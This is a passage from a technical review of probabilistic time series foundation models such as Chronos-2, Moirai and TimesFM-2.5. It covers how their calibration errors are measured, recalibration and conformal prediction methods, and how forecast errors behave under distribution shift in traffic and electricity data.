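Most models score closer together on the stricter measures than on pooled calibration error. TimesFM-2.5's pooled error is 48% higher than TiRex's, but its QCE-avg is only 8% higher. Moirai-Large has the lowest pooled error of all 14 models (0.048), yet its QCE-avg is the same as Chronos-2's. Choosing among the better models by pooled calibration therefore means relying on differences that mostly disappear under the stricter measures.

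Sundial remains clearly the worst, with 80% intervals that cover only 40% of outcomes. Its corrected conditioning gap is small because it is overconfident almost everywhere, so few errors of opposite sign cancel.

Longer horizons hide more calibration error. On the 21 datasets with tasks of all three lengths, the horizon gap rose from 0.017 for short forecasts to 0.047 for long ones, and the error at the worst step rose from 0.130 to 0.297. Some of the increase in worst-step error comes from having more steps, because the maximum of 737 noisy values tends to be larger than the maximum of 49.

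### Pollution peaks, congestion and the hour of the day

Moirai-Small has a pooled error of 0.015 on hourly air pollution data, which would normally count as excellent, but its calibration varies with the predicted value. Among the fifth of forecasts with the highest predicted values, 27% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile, when 10% should. Among the lowest fifth, about 2% fall below it. The model therefore overstates the probability of the pollution peaks it predicts. An authority that closed roads whenever the 0.1 quantile exceeded a legal limit would close them unnecessarily much more often than it expected.

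Chronos-T5-Small makes what looks like the opposite mistake on five-minute traffic speeds in Seattle. A calibrated 0.9 quantile would be exceeded 10% of the time, but speeds exceed the model's 29% of the time when it predicts congestion and only 4% when it predicts free-flowing traffic. The pooled error is 0.031. In both cases the forecasts are too extreme, like those of the overreacting forecaster.

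In a third case, on hourly Seattle speeds, Moirai-Small has a pooled error of only 0.008 but a step-wise error of 0.098. Its coverage rises and falls with the hour being forecast, and errors of up to 38 percentage points cancel when pooled over the 48 steps. Anyone planning for a particular hour of the next day would face that hour's full error.

### Agreement with the earlier results

Adler and colleagues based their favourable verdict mainly on pooled errors, so these results are largely compatible with it. They also measured calibration at each step, and on the review, sales and crime data the error stayed near or below 0.05 even 64 steps ahead. However, their forecasts started only a few steps apart, so on hourly data the same step fell on different hours of the day, and errors tied to the hour could cancel within each step. In the Seattle data, each window is two days long and the next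 begins where it ends, so a given step always falls on the same hour. A step-wise measure can therefore miss a daily pattern if the starting times vary. A hospital that issues forecasts around the clock should calculate coverage by hour of the day as well as by step.

### Noise and significance tests

Each step has fewer outcomes than the pooled data, so chance inflates the step-wise error more than the pooled one. With 200 independent windows, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a step-wise error of about 0.024, while the average horizon gap in the study is 0.028. Chance adds less when a model also has real calibration errors, but the 40% figure includes this noise and probably overstates how much miscalibration pooling hides.

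*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* therefore tests whether each gap is larger than chance would produce. For the conditioning gap, the test records which outcomes in each series fell below which quantiles, then shuffles these records among the series 999 times. This keeps the coverage at every step the same but breaks any link with the predicted values. For the horizon gap, the test resamples whole series and shifts the coverages so that all steps have the same average. A gap is significant if at most about 5% of the shuffled or resampled datasets produce one at least as large.

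Of the 686 combinations with at least two series, 82% had a significant horizon gap and 65% had a significant conditioning gap. Only about 5% would be significant by chance, so both effects are real and common, although their sizes are uncertain. For datasets with fewer than 50 windows, the average conditioning gap was 0.063, of which 0.043 was noise. For those with 1,000 windows or more, it was 0.035, of which 0.011 was noise. A raw gap measured over a short test period is therefore unreliable.

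A non-significant result is also weak evidence of good calibration. In simulations where calibration did depend on the predicted value, the test detected this nearly every time when errors at neighbouring steps were unrelated or moderately correlated, but only 48% of the time when their correlation was 0.9. Errors in real forecasts often persist from one step to the next.

### What the isotonic estimate misses

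Few forecasts share exactly the same predicted quantile, so the study combines similar ones. It uses isotonic regression, which sorts the forecasts by predicted value and fits a coverage curve that never falls. Wherever coverage falls from one forecast to the next, the method replaces both values with their average, and it repeats this until no falls remain. The method does not require choosing a group size, and its result does not depend on the units of the data.

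The drawback is that the isotonic estimate averages out coverage that falls as the predicted value rises. Suppose half of a model's predicted medians are low and half are high, and outcomes always fall below the low medians and never below the high ones. The true QCE at the median is 0.5, the worst possible, but the isotonic estimate is zero.

This matters for safety because a forecaster who underreacts produces falling coverage. If $0.5X$ replaces $1.5X$ in the earlier example, the forecast is again perfectly calibrated on average and has the same QCE of 0.11, but outcomes now exceed the 0.9 quantile 25% of the time when $X$ is 1.5. The forecaster underestimates peaks, which is the more dangerous mistake for a grid operator, but the isotonic estimate would be close to zero.

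The study lists seven combinations of model and dataset with significant conditioning gaps, and the forecasts are too extreme in all of them. But the estimate can hardly detect forecasts that are not extreme enough, so the list cannot show which error is more common, which weakens one of the study's conclusions. A simple check that can detect both errors is to divide the forecasts into fifths by predicted value and calculate the coverage in each.

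### Outcomes that repeat one value

Coverage can also be misleading when a single value occurs very often. Solar output at night is always zero, and a perfect forecast sets every quantile to zero. Every outcome then counts as covered at every quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, so this perfect forecast has a calibration error of 0.5. Pooling night and daytime forecasts makes this effect less visible, but it shows up fully when calibration is computed separately for forecasts of zero.

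The most extreme case in the study is a dataset of car part sales in which 79% of values are zero. Moirai-Large has a step-wise error of 0.050 there and a QCE-avg of 0.239. Some of this error is a real fault, because the model predicts negative lower quantiles for parts that rarely sell, and sales can never fall below them. Such datasets have little effect on the overall result, though, since leaving out every dataset in which more than 5% of values are the same number lowers the average conditioning gap only from 0.035 to 0.033.

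Gneiting and colleagues' PIT has a standard correction for repeated values. If the forecast gives a repeated value its own probability, Gneiting and Resin draw the PIT at random between the forecast probability of falling below that value and the probability of not exceeding it. A perfect forecast then passes the PIT check. However, the correction needs the full forecast distribution, which models that output nine quantiles only approximate.

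### Calibration for each individual input

A clinician would ideally want probabilities that are right for this patient now, not just on average over similar forecasts. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved that no test on finite data can verify this without further assumptions, because each input, such as a particular context window, occurs only once and has a single outcome.

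The proof compares two cases. In the first, the outcome for each input is random, and the forecaster states its distribution correctly. In the second, one outcome for every possible input is drawn at random and fixed in advance. The input then determines the outcome, so a forecast with any spread is wrong for every input. But if no input repeats in the data, the data look the same in both cases. So if the forecaster passes a test with some probability in the first case, there must be a version of the second in which it passes with at least that probability, even though its forecasts are wrong.

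The same argument rules out verifying calibration on every large subgroup at once, even if each subgroup must contain nearly half of the data. Constructing intervals is also limited. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), a method that guarantees coverage for every input, whatever the data distribution, must produce intervals of infinite average length. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a textbook version of the theorem, in which a 90% interval must include each conceivable outcome at least 90% of the time. These proofs assume independent observations. Time series observations are dependent, but the problem remains because only one future is observed for each context window.

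Progress therefore depends on assuming that similar cases behave similarly. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that miscalibration in classifiers is detectable only if the true probabilities vary smoothly enough with the predictions. This kind of assumption is plausible for a single number, such as a predicted quantile, but much less useful for a context window of 500 values, because hardly any two windows are close to each other. Zhao and colleagues add that the assumption is usually hard to verify.

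An organisation can test calibration within a few predefined groups, and predicted value is only one way to define them. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) examines forecasts of daily bike rentals by Chronos, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5. The models' errors grow when the series becomes more volatile, so intervals can have the right coverage overall and still be unreliable over a given stretch of 100 forecasts. Grouping forecasts by predicted quantile could miss this, because a model may predict the same value in a calm month and a volatile one.

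Calibration can also vary with the quantity being forecast. In the simulated supply chain of *ISOMORPH* (2026), Moirai's 80% intervals covered 80% to 84% of demand outcomes and TimesFM's covered 76% to 80%, while the coverage of Chronos's intervals fell from 69.5% to 63.0% as the horizon grew. For order backlogs and fill rates, coverage was considerably further from 80% and depended more on the horizon.

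The amount of data limits how many groups are worth testing. Splitting a year of daily forecasts into five equal groups by predicted value leaves only 73 days in each, too few to tell reliably whether outcomes exceed the 0.9 quantile 10% or 15% of the time.

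## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts after training

A grid operator can correct a model's miscalibrated probabilities without retraining it. Comparing past forecasts with their outcomes shows how far off the probabilities were, and the operator can then relabel the model's quantiles or build new intervals from its past errors. Both methods leave the model unchanged, unlike test-time adaptation, which updates it as data arrive. These corrections work only as long as future errors resemble past ones.

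### Relabelling quantiles

Suppose daily peak demand has been at or below the predicted 0.9 quantile on only 80% of past days. The table shows the observed coverage at five levels and the model's quantiles for tomorrow.

| Nominal level | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes at or below the quantile | 50% | 70% | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| Tomorrow's quantile (megawatts) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,180 | 1,260 |

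The operator needs the quantile level whose forecasts have covered 90% of outcomes. Coverage reaches 90% a quarter of the way from 0.95 to 0.99, at 0.96, so the corrected 0.9 quantile for tomorrow is 1,200 megawatts instead of 1,150. In general, relabelling replaces the quantile $F^{-1}(\tau)$ with $F^{-1}(g(\tau))$, where $g$ is a non-decreasing function, and here $g(0.9) = 0.96$. The operator could also keep 1,150 megawatts and call it the 0.8 quantile.

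*Isotonic recalibration* does what the example did: it takes the observed coverages and interpolates between them. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve, $\sigma(a \,\text{logit}(\tau) + b)$, where $\text{logit}(\tau) = \ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. With $a = 0.63$ and $b = 0$, the curve matches the coverages at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 almost exactly and reaches 90% coverage at level 0.97. *Kernel-based recalibration* uses the PIT values $u_i$ of past outcomes and estimates coverage at level $t$ as

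$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(100\,(t - u_i)\big).$$

This is a smoothed count of the outcomes below the level. An outcome counts as 0.73 instead of 1 if its PIT value is 0.01 below $t$, and as 0.27 instead of 0 if its PIT value is 0.01 above $t$.

The three methods give nearly the same results at the quantile levels used for fitting, because they estimate the same coverage curve there, but they differ widely beyond those levels. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted each method on levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and applied it to more extreme quantiles. The table shows the average coverage error for four models on 42 datasets.

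| Level | No recalibration | Isotonic | Kernel-based | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| 0.95 | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

Isotonic recalibration doubled the error at 0.99 because its map is flat outside the fitted range, which gives the 0.99 quantile the same label as the 0.9 quantile. When the fit included the extreme levels, it was the most accurate method, with an error of 0.017 at 0.99. An operator who needs extreme quantiles should include them in the fit, or use Platt scaling if that is impossible. Some models do not predict a high enough quantile for either correction to work. The highest quantile that TimesFM-3 predicts is 0.9, so if that quantile covers only 80% of outcomes, there is no higher one to replace it.

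### The limits of a single map

All these methods apply a single map to every forecast step and every predicted value. The same study proves a theorem about what such a map can achieve.

A single map can remove all of the pooled error if pooled coverage changes continuously with the level. Coverage rises from 0 at the lowest level to 1 at the highest, so it reaches every target in between at some level.

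The step-wise error is harder to remove. For every map $g$,

$$\text{PCE}_{\text{avg}}^{\,g} \ge \frac{\Delta_H}{2},$$

where $\Delta_H$ is the horizon gap, the part of the step-wise error that cancels in pooling. In the earlier example, the 0.9 quantile covered 98% of outcomes at 03:00 and 82% at 18:00, so the gap was 8 percentage points. A higher level leaves the 03:00 coverage at least 8 points too high, and a lower level leaves the 18:00 coverage at least 8 points too low. Either way, the average over the two hours is at least 4 points.

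Removing the pooled error can also increase the value-conditioned error, by almost 0.5 in the worst case. Suppose summer and winter days are equally common and a model predicts the same median for all of them. Demand is below that median on every summer day but on only 2% of winter days, so pooled coverage is 51%. Conditioning on the predicted median doesn't separate the seasons, so the value-conditioned error is only 0.01. In the proof's construction, any recalibration map that brings pooled coverage to 50% replaces the median with a lower quantile, which has a different value in each season. Demand is then always below it in summer and never in winter, so the value-conditioned error is 0.5. The forecasts are hardly worse, because most of this error already existed but the measure could not detect it while both seasons had the same predicted median.

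### Recalibration on later data

The study tested recalibration as a user would apply it, fitting each map on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and measuring calibration on the later ones. It covered 14 models and 42 datasets. The table shows the change in each error after isotonic recalibration. The last column shows the change when the calibration windows were drawn at random from the whole period.

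| Model | Pooled error | Step-wise error | Value-conditioned error | Pooled error, random windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% | −83% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% | −76% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% | −69% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% | −58% |
| Moirai-Large | −12% | −1% | −2% | −44% |
| All 14 models | −37% | −19% | −15% | −67% |

The horizon gap grew by 24%, which can happen even when calibration improves. In the earlier case of two hours with 88% and 72% coverage at the 0.9 level, the gap was zero. If relabelling raises both coverages by 10 points, to 98% and 82%, the pooled error falls from 10 points to zero. But one hour is now 8 points too high and the other 8 points too low, so the step-wise error and the gap are both 8 points.

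The chronological figure of 37% is the relevant one for deployment, because an operator has only past data when fitting the map. Randomly drawn windows come partly from the test period, so they carry information about conditions that the operator could not yet know. For TiRex, using random windows would raise the measured improvement from 16% to 58%. The chronological test is not fully strict, since 11 of the 42 datasets have only one window per series and the study had to split those by series instead of by time.

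Recalibration reduced the step-wise error in 62% of model-dataset combinations, with the largest gains where calibration had been worst. If a model is already well calibrated, a recalibration map fitted on old data can easily add more error than it removes, so the operator should check the map on later forecasts before using it.

A badly calibrated model can gain a lot from relabelling. Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle covered only 77% of outcomes before relabelling and 91% after. The corrected intervals run from the model's 0.021 quantile to its 0.975 quantile, instead of from 0.05 to 0.95.

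Recalibration mostly failed to remove errors that depend on the hour or the predicted value. For Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly Seattle speeds, whose coverage rises and falls with the time of day, the step-wise error rose from 0.105 to 0.117. The same model still overstated the probability of the pollution peaks it predicted, and its conditioning gap fell only from 0.041 to 0.038. A separate recalibration map for each hour could correct the daily pattern, but there would be far fewer past forecasts for fitting each map.

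### Intervals from past errors

*Split conformal prediction* ignores the model's stated probabilities and sets the width of an interval from the size of its past errors. To build an interval that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the user

1. runs the model on $n$ past dates that it was not trained on and records each absolute error $|y_i - \hat y_i|$,
2. sorts the errors and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, called $\hat q$,
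3. issues the interval from $\hat y - \hat q$ to $\hat y + \hat q$ for the next outcome.

For a 90% interval based on 19 past errors, $\hat q$ is the 18th smallest error. The method assumes that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 19 past errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take each of the 20 ranks, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. This coverage holds for any model and any distribution of errors without ties, although a bad model gets wide intervals.

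*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a variant of conformal prediction for models that predict quantiles. It measures how far each outcome fell outside the predicted interval and moves both ends by the same amount. This keeps the model's information about which days are more uncertain.

Time series usually violate exchangeability. Large errors cluster during a heat wave, so their order matters, and errors from spring may be a poor guide to those in August. In *Conformal prediction for time series*, Xu and Xie (2020) instead assume that recent errors are independent and identically distributed, or at least that their dependence fades quickly, and that the model approximates the true relationship well. A sudden change in conditions can break these assumptions too.

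### Conformal prediction with foundation models

Pretrained models suit split conformal prediction because they need no local training data, which leaves nearly all of the history for calibration. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Lag-Llama on hourly electricity load in Texas and three collections of daily, weekly and monthly series. With a year of hourly data, the pretrained models used 512 hours as context and the other 8,248 for calibration. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, had to split the same data between training and calibration.

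The table shows results for day-ahead load forecasts with a target of 90% coverage, averaged over 20 test days. Relative width compares each interval with the one around a plain naive forecast.

| Method | Coverage, 93 days of history | Relative width | Coverage, 365 days of history | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 91.3% | 0.31 | 86.3% | 0.27 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 89.4% | 0.32 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
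| TimesFM-1.0 | 90.0% | 0.34 | 89.8% | 0.29 |
| LightGBM, 80% for training | 89.0% | 0.43 | 89.0% | 0.37 |
| Seasonal naive | 79.2% | 0.88 | 91.7% | 0.46 |

With three months of history, Chronos-Bolt's intervals were about a quarter narrower than LightGBM's and had slightly better coverage, which supports using pretrained models when data are scarce. With a full year, coverage for Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.0 fell below the target. Achour and colleagues attribute this to the violation of exchangeability, and errors from other seasons could well have made the intervals too narrow. But 20 days is a small sample, and the test days for the two histories probably differed, so chance could also explain a 5-point gap.

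Across all four datasets and three horizons, the coverage of the Chronos and TimesFM models ranged from 79% to 98%, so the calibration step did not guarantee 90% coverage in practice. The study also discards the quantiles that some of the models predict and never tests whether conformal intervals improve on them, which is the comparison that matters most to a TSFM user. It uses intervals of the same width at every forecast step, although errors usually grow with the horizon.

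More recent conformal methods can correct a forecast's bias as data arrive or cover a whole forecast path at once. According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), several of these have not yet been tested on foundation models.

### Adjusting the level after each outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, responds to changing conditions by tracking its own misses. It replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ and updates it after every outcome:

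$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome missed the interval and 0 otherwise. The next interval uses the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors, so a lower level makes it wider. With a 10% target and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The level stays put on average when there are nine hits for every miss.

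For any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chose, the share of misses after $T$ forecasts satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. This bound falls to one percentage point only after 18,100 forecasts, about two years of hourly forecasts or 50 years of daily ones. A larger step size shortens this period but makes the interval width less stable.

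The proof relies on the interval becoming infinitely wide when $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, so that it cannot miss again until $\alpha_t$ recovers. A forecaster could satisfy the same guarantee by issuing an infinite interval nine times and an empty one the tenth time, which would be useless to a grid operator. Good average coverage is meaningful only if the intervals are also reasonably narrow.

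The guarantee also covers only forecasts one step ahead. For longer horizons, each outcome arrives several steps after its forecast, and *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) notes that no one has established a long-run guarantee for the usual multi-step version. Two related methods that adjust the width directly, PID control and AcMCP, have a long-run guarantee at each horizon if the errors are bounded.

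*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight ways of building 90% intervals around ARIMA forecasts made 12 months ahead for more than 3,000 monthly sales series. Five methods reached the 90% target: ACI, AcMCP, split conformal prediction with a separate width for each step, a method that pools errors across series, and ARIMA's own intervals. The other three, including Xu and Xie's method, fell short.

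The comparison then ranked the methods by the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for each miss to the interval's width. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed. Split conformal prediction with step-specific widths came first, followed by ARIMA's own intervals and then ACI. Adaptation therefore did not improve the score on these data, and neither did most of the more complicated methods. The comparison used default settings and took its ARIMA forecasts from two software libraries, which may have affected the ranking. It included no foundation models, so it cannot show which method would work best with one.

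### Average coverage and coverage in a crisis

Suppose a hospital forecasts daily admissions for 1,000 days, 20 of which fall in an epidemic. If its 90% intervals miss on all 20 epidemic days, when the hospital most needs them, and on 80 other days, they still cover exactly 90% of outcomes overall.

ACI can produce this pattern because it reacts only after misses. If a sudden shift put every outcome outside the interval, a level starting at 0.1 would need 23 misses in a row to fall below zero, unless the new errors widened the interval sooner. In the original tests, Gibbs and Candès applied ACI to the volatility of 12 shares, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, and its coverage varied no more than chance would explain. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so calm months could offset a few bad weeks. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference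 for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), derives bounds for shorter periods, but these bounds loosen as conditions change faster.

Electricity prices show the same contrast over a shorter period. Wang and Girolimetto built 90% intervals around the Australian market operator's 15- to 60-minute-ahead price forecasts for New South Wales in April 2026. All five methods had overall coverage between 88.9% and 90.5%, but coverage over 25-hour stretches varied noticeably.

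Forcing average coverage closer to its target can make individual intervals less reliable. Over 10,000 forecasts in stable conditions, a perfectly calibrated 90% interval misses about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must keep the count much closer to 1,000 has to widen its intervals after too many misses and narrow them after too few, even though conditions have not changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can match split conformal prediction's performance on stable data, up to a constant factor, while guaranteeing that the share of misses approaches its target at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ or slower over $T$ forecasts. Any faster guarantee, including that of ACI with a fixed step size, makes coverage at individual moments less accurate.

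After a known change, the best correction depends on what the user needs. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) reports that a 90% interval fixed before Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. A forecaster who needs the next interval to be reliable should recalculate its width using only errors since the change. With $n$ independent errors, its coverage comes within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the target. A forecaster who needs the right share of misses over a whole period should instead restart adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which brings that share within about $1/n$ of the target but guarantees nothing about the next interval. However, across nine announced changes in power markets and at a central bank, restarting ACI brought a detectable gain only after the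 one large change.

None of these corrections helps with the first outcome after an unexpected change. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that such a shift can move the outcome so far that the interval misses it with a probability close to one. Forecasters can prepare better for difficult periods they can recognise in advance. In the simulations of *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), ACI and split conformal prediction had reasonable average coverage but missed too often where the data were noisy, because their intervals had almost the same width everywhere. Methods that gave more weight to errors from similar conditions widened the intervals there and kept average coverage near 90%. A grid operator whose records contain enough heat waves could do the same, giving more weight to errors from past heat waves when another is forecast.

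## Distribution shift and changes of operating regime

The corrections in the previous section work only while future errors resemble past ones. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of a model's training or validation and those of its use, can break that assumption. Some very large shifts do no lasting harm. If a town joins a regional grid and adds 100 megawatts to demand at every hour, most TSFMs will soon forecast the new series as well as the old one, though the same models can fail on an ordinary Saturday.

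### Kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Level or scale | Demand is 100 megawatts higher at every hour, or twice as high |
| Dynamics | Unusually high demand fades within an hour instead of lasting all day |
| Relation to outside drivers | Cold weather raises demand after households install electric heating |
| New location | The operator applies a model to a district it has never tested |
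| Recurring regime | Weekends, peak hours, heat waves |

These kinds of shift overlap, since a weekend can change the level of demand, its daily pattern and its response to the weather at once. Recurring regimes have the practical advantage that earlier examples are usually on record.

*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) makes a coarser division between *temporal shift*, where the distribution of the values changes but their relation to the inputs stays the same, and *concept drift*, where that relation changes. Normalising the data, the standard defence, deals only with temporal shift.

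A simple model of a series shows how different these changes can be. In a first-order autoregressive process,

$$x_t = \mu + \phi\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t,$$

Suppose a series follows $y_t = \mu + \phi(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu$ is the level, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\phi$ is the share of each deviation that remains one step later. If $\phi$ drops from 0.9 to 0.3 while the noise grows just enough to keep the standard deviation of the series at 1, a histogram of the readings looks the same before and after. But the one-step root mean squared error of a forecaster who keeps using 0.9 rises from 0.44 to 1.13.

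A TSFM can in principle estimate the new persistence from its context window. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (Choi, Shook and Dubrawski, 2026) reports that Chronos-2's internal vectors change steadily as $\phi$ rises. A linear classifier using those vectors could also distinguish changes in mean, changes in variance and trends within a 128-step window, even when the changes were weak. The vectors therefore contain information about persistence and these other changes, but the experiment did not test whether that information improves the forecasts.

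### What per-window normalisation does

Many TSFMs subtract the mean $m(x)$ of the context window $x$ and divide by its standard deviation $s(x)$, which gives a standardised window $z$. The network $g$ makes its forecast on this standard scale, and the software then converts the result back:

$$z = \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)}, \qquad f(x) = m(x) + s(x)\,g(z).$$

Now multiply every reading by $a > 0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\,m(x) + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\,s(x)$, so the standardised window is

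$$\frac{(ax + b) - (a\,m(x) + b)}{a\,s(x)} = z.$$

The network receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same output. Converting that output back gives

$$f(ax+b) = \big(a\,m(x) + b\big) + a\,s(x)\,g(z) = a\,f(x) + b.$$

This property is called *affine equivariance*. For example, a context window of 90, 110, 90 and 110 megawatts has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. If the network outputs −0.8, the forecast is 92. Doubling the readings and adding 50 gives 230, 270, 230 and 270, with mean 250 and standard deviation 20. The network again outputs −0.8, so the forecast is 234, which is 2 × 92 + 50. If the outcome is also doubled and increased by 50, from 95 to 240, the error grows from 3 to 6 megawatts but remains 0.3 standard deviations.

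*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested the property on released models. Doubling a real traffic window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed the model's error by 0.78%, which the paper attributes to rounding in low-precision arithmetic. The deviations were negligible for TimesFM-2.5, which normalises each patch using running statistics. *Foundation or Formula?* reports that TimesFM-3 also removes a linear trend from strongly trending inputs.

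This protection works only if the context window and the forecast horizon shift together, so it does not help if the change comes between them. It also prevents the model from using the absolute level. A heart rate fluctuating around 180 beats per minute is much more likely to fall than one fluctuating around 60, but an equivariant model forecasts the same change for both if their context windows have the same shape.

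### Why distance measures can mislead

People who monitor deployed models often measure how far new data have moved from old data. One common measure is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions:

$$W_1(F, G) = \int_0^1 \big|F^{-1}(u) - G^{-1}(u)\big|\,du.$$

In the example, the two sets of readings are 150 megawatts apart, 15 times the original standard deviation, although the forecasts are just as good relative to the variation in the data. If $a = 1$, the distance is $|b|$, which can grow without limit while the error stays the same. The autoregressive example shows the opposite problem, with a distance of zero and a much larger error.

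Bishi and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used traffic speeds from Los Angeles (METR-LA, 207 sensors) and the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY, 325 sensors), and vehicle counts from San Diego (LargeST-SD, 716 sensors). Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 received the last 512 readings from each sensor and forecast the next 12. In each dataset, the study compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak with peak hours, and one geographical cluster of sensors with the rest. The table shows the distance for each shift and the change in mean absolute error.

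| Data | Shift | $W_1$ | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (mph) | weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area (mph) | weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego (vehicles per 15 minutes) | weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
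| | off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, but both models had lower errors during those hours. The largest increase in error came on San Diego weekends, which had the smallest distance in their dataset. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Two other measures, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions and the difference in means, also gave negative correlations. So did distances computed on standardised windows, although these distances still ignore the order of the readings.

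However, absolute error can make some of these results look more harmless than they are. If traffic halves, an equivariant model's error in vehicles also halves, even though its forecasts are no better in relative terms. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its relative error rose by 63%. Bishi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using each model's advantage over a historical average. With this measure, the correlation was 0.02, and San Diego weekends were still the worst case.

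With nine shifts, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.7. The study covers one field and two models, and the sign of the San Diego sensor result depends on the number of sensor clusters. The study is good evidence that a low distance doesn't guarantee safety, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that, but it is much weaker evidence that distance is uninformative in general.

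In an earlier study, *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) did find a positive relation in some cases. They trained two forecasting architectures, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30 datasets. The correlation between the loss and the distance from training to test dataset was above 0.60 for models trained on traffic or electricity data, but negative for models trained on hourly Uber trips.

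These results do not really conflict with those from traffic. Chen and colleagues compared whole datasets rather than regimes within one, and trained their models from scratch on a single source. Their distance measure also uses the means and covariances of 48-step windows, so it reflects how readings at different steps move together, which Bishi and colleagues' measures ignore. Such a measure might work better for regimes too, but neither study tested this.

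### San Diego's Saturdays

The weekend failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM-2.5's error was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays.

The length of the context window probably explains this. In San Diego, 512 readings cover 128 hours, a little over five days. A forecast made at noon on Saturday uses data back to 04:00 on Monday, so the window contains five working days and no earlier Saturday. By Sunday, the window contains a Saturday. The historical average uses the timestamp and records from earlier weekends, and it beat both pretrained models.

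The table shows the weekend errors of several forecasters. Graph WaveNet, a neural network trained on this dataset, also uses readings from other sensors.

| Forecaster | Weekend error (vehicles per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.21 |
| Historical average | 21.57 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 with test-time adaptation | 27.80 |

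Graph WaveNet also did badly when its training data excluded weekends. The amount of data was not the reason, since training only on weekends gave an error of 15.60, while training on an equally small set of weekdays gave 29.27.

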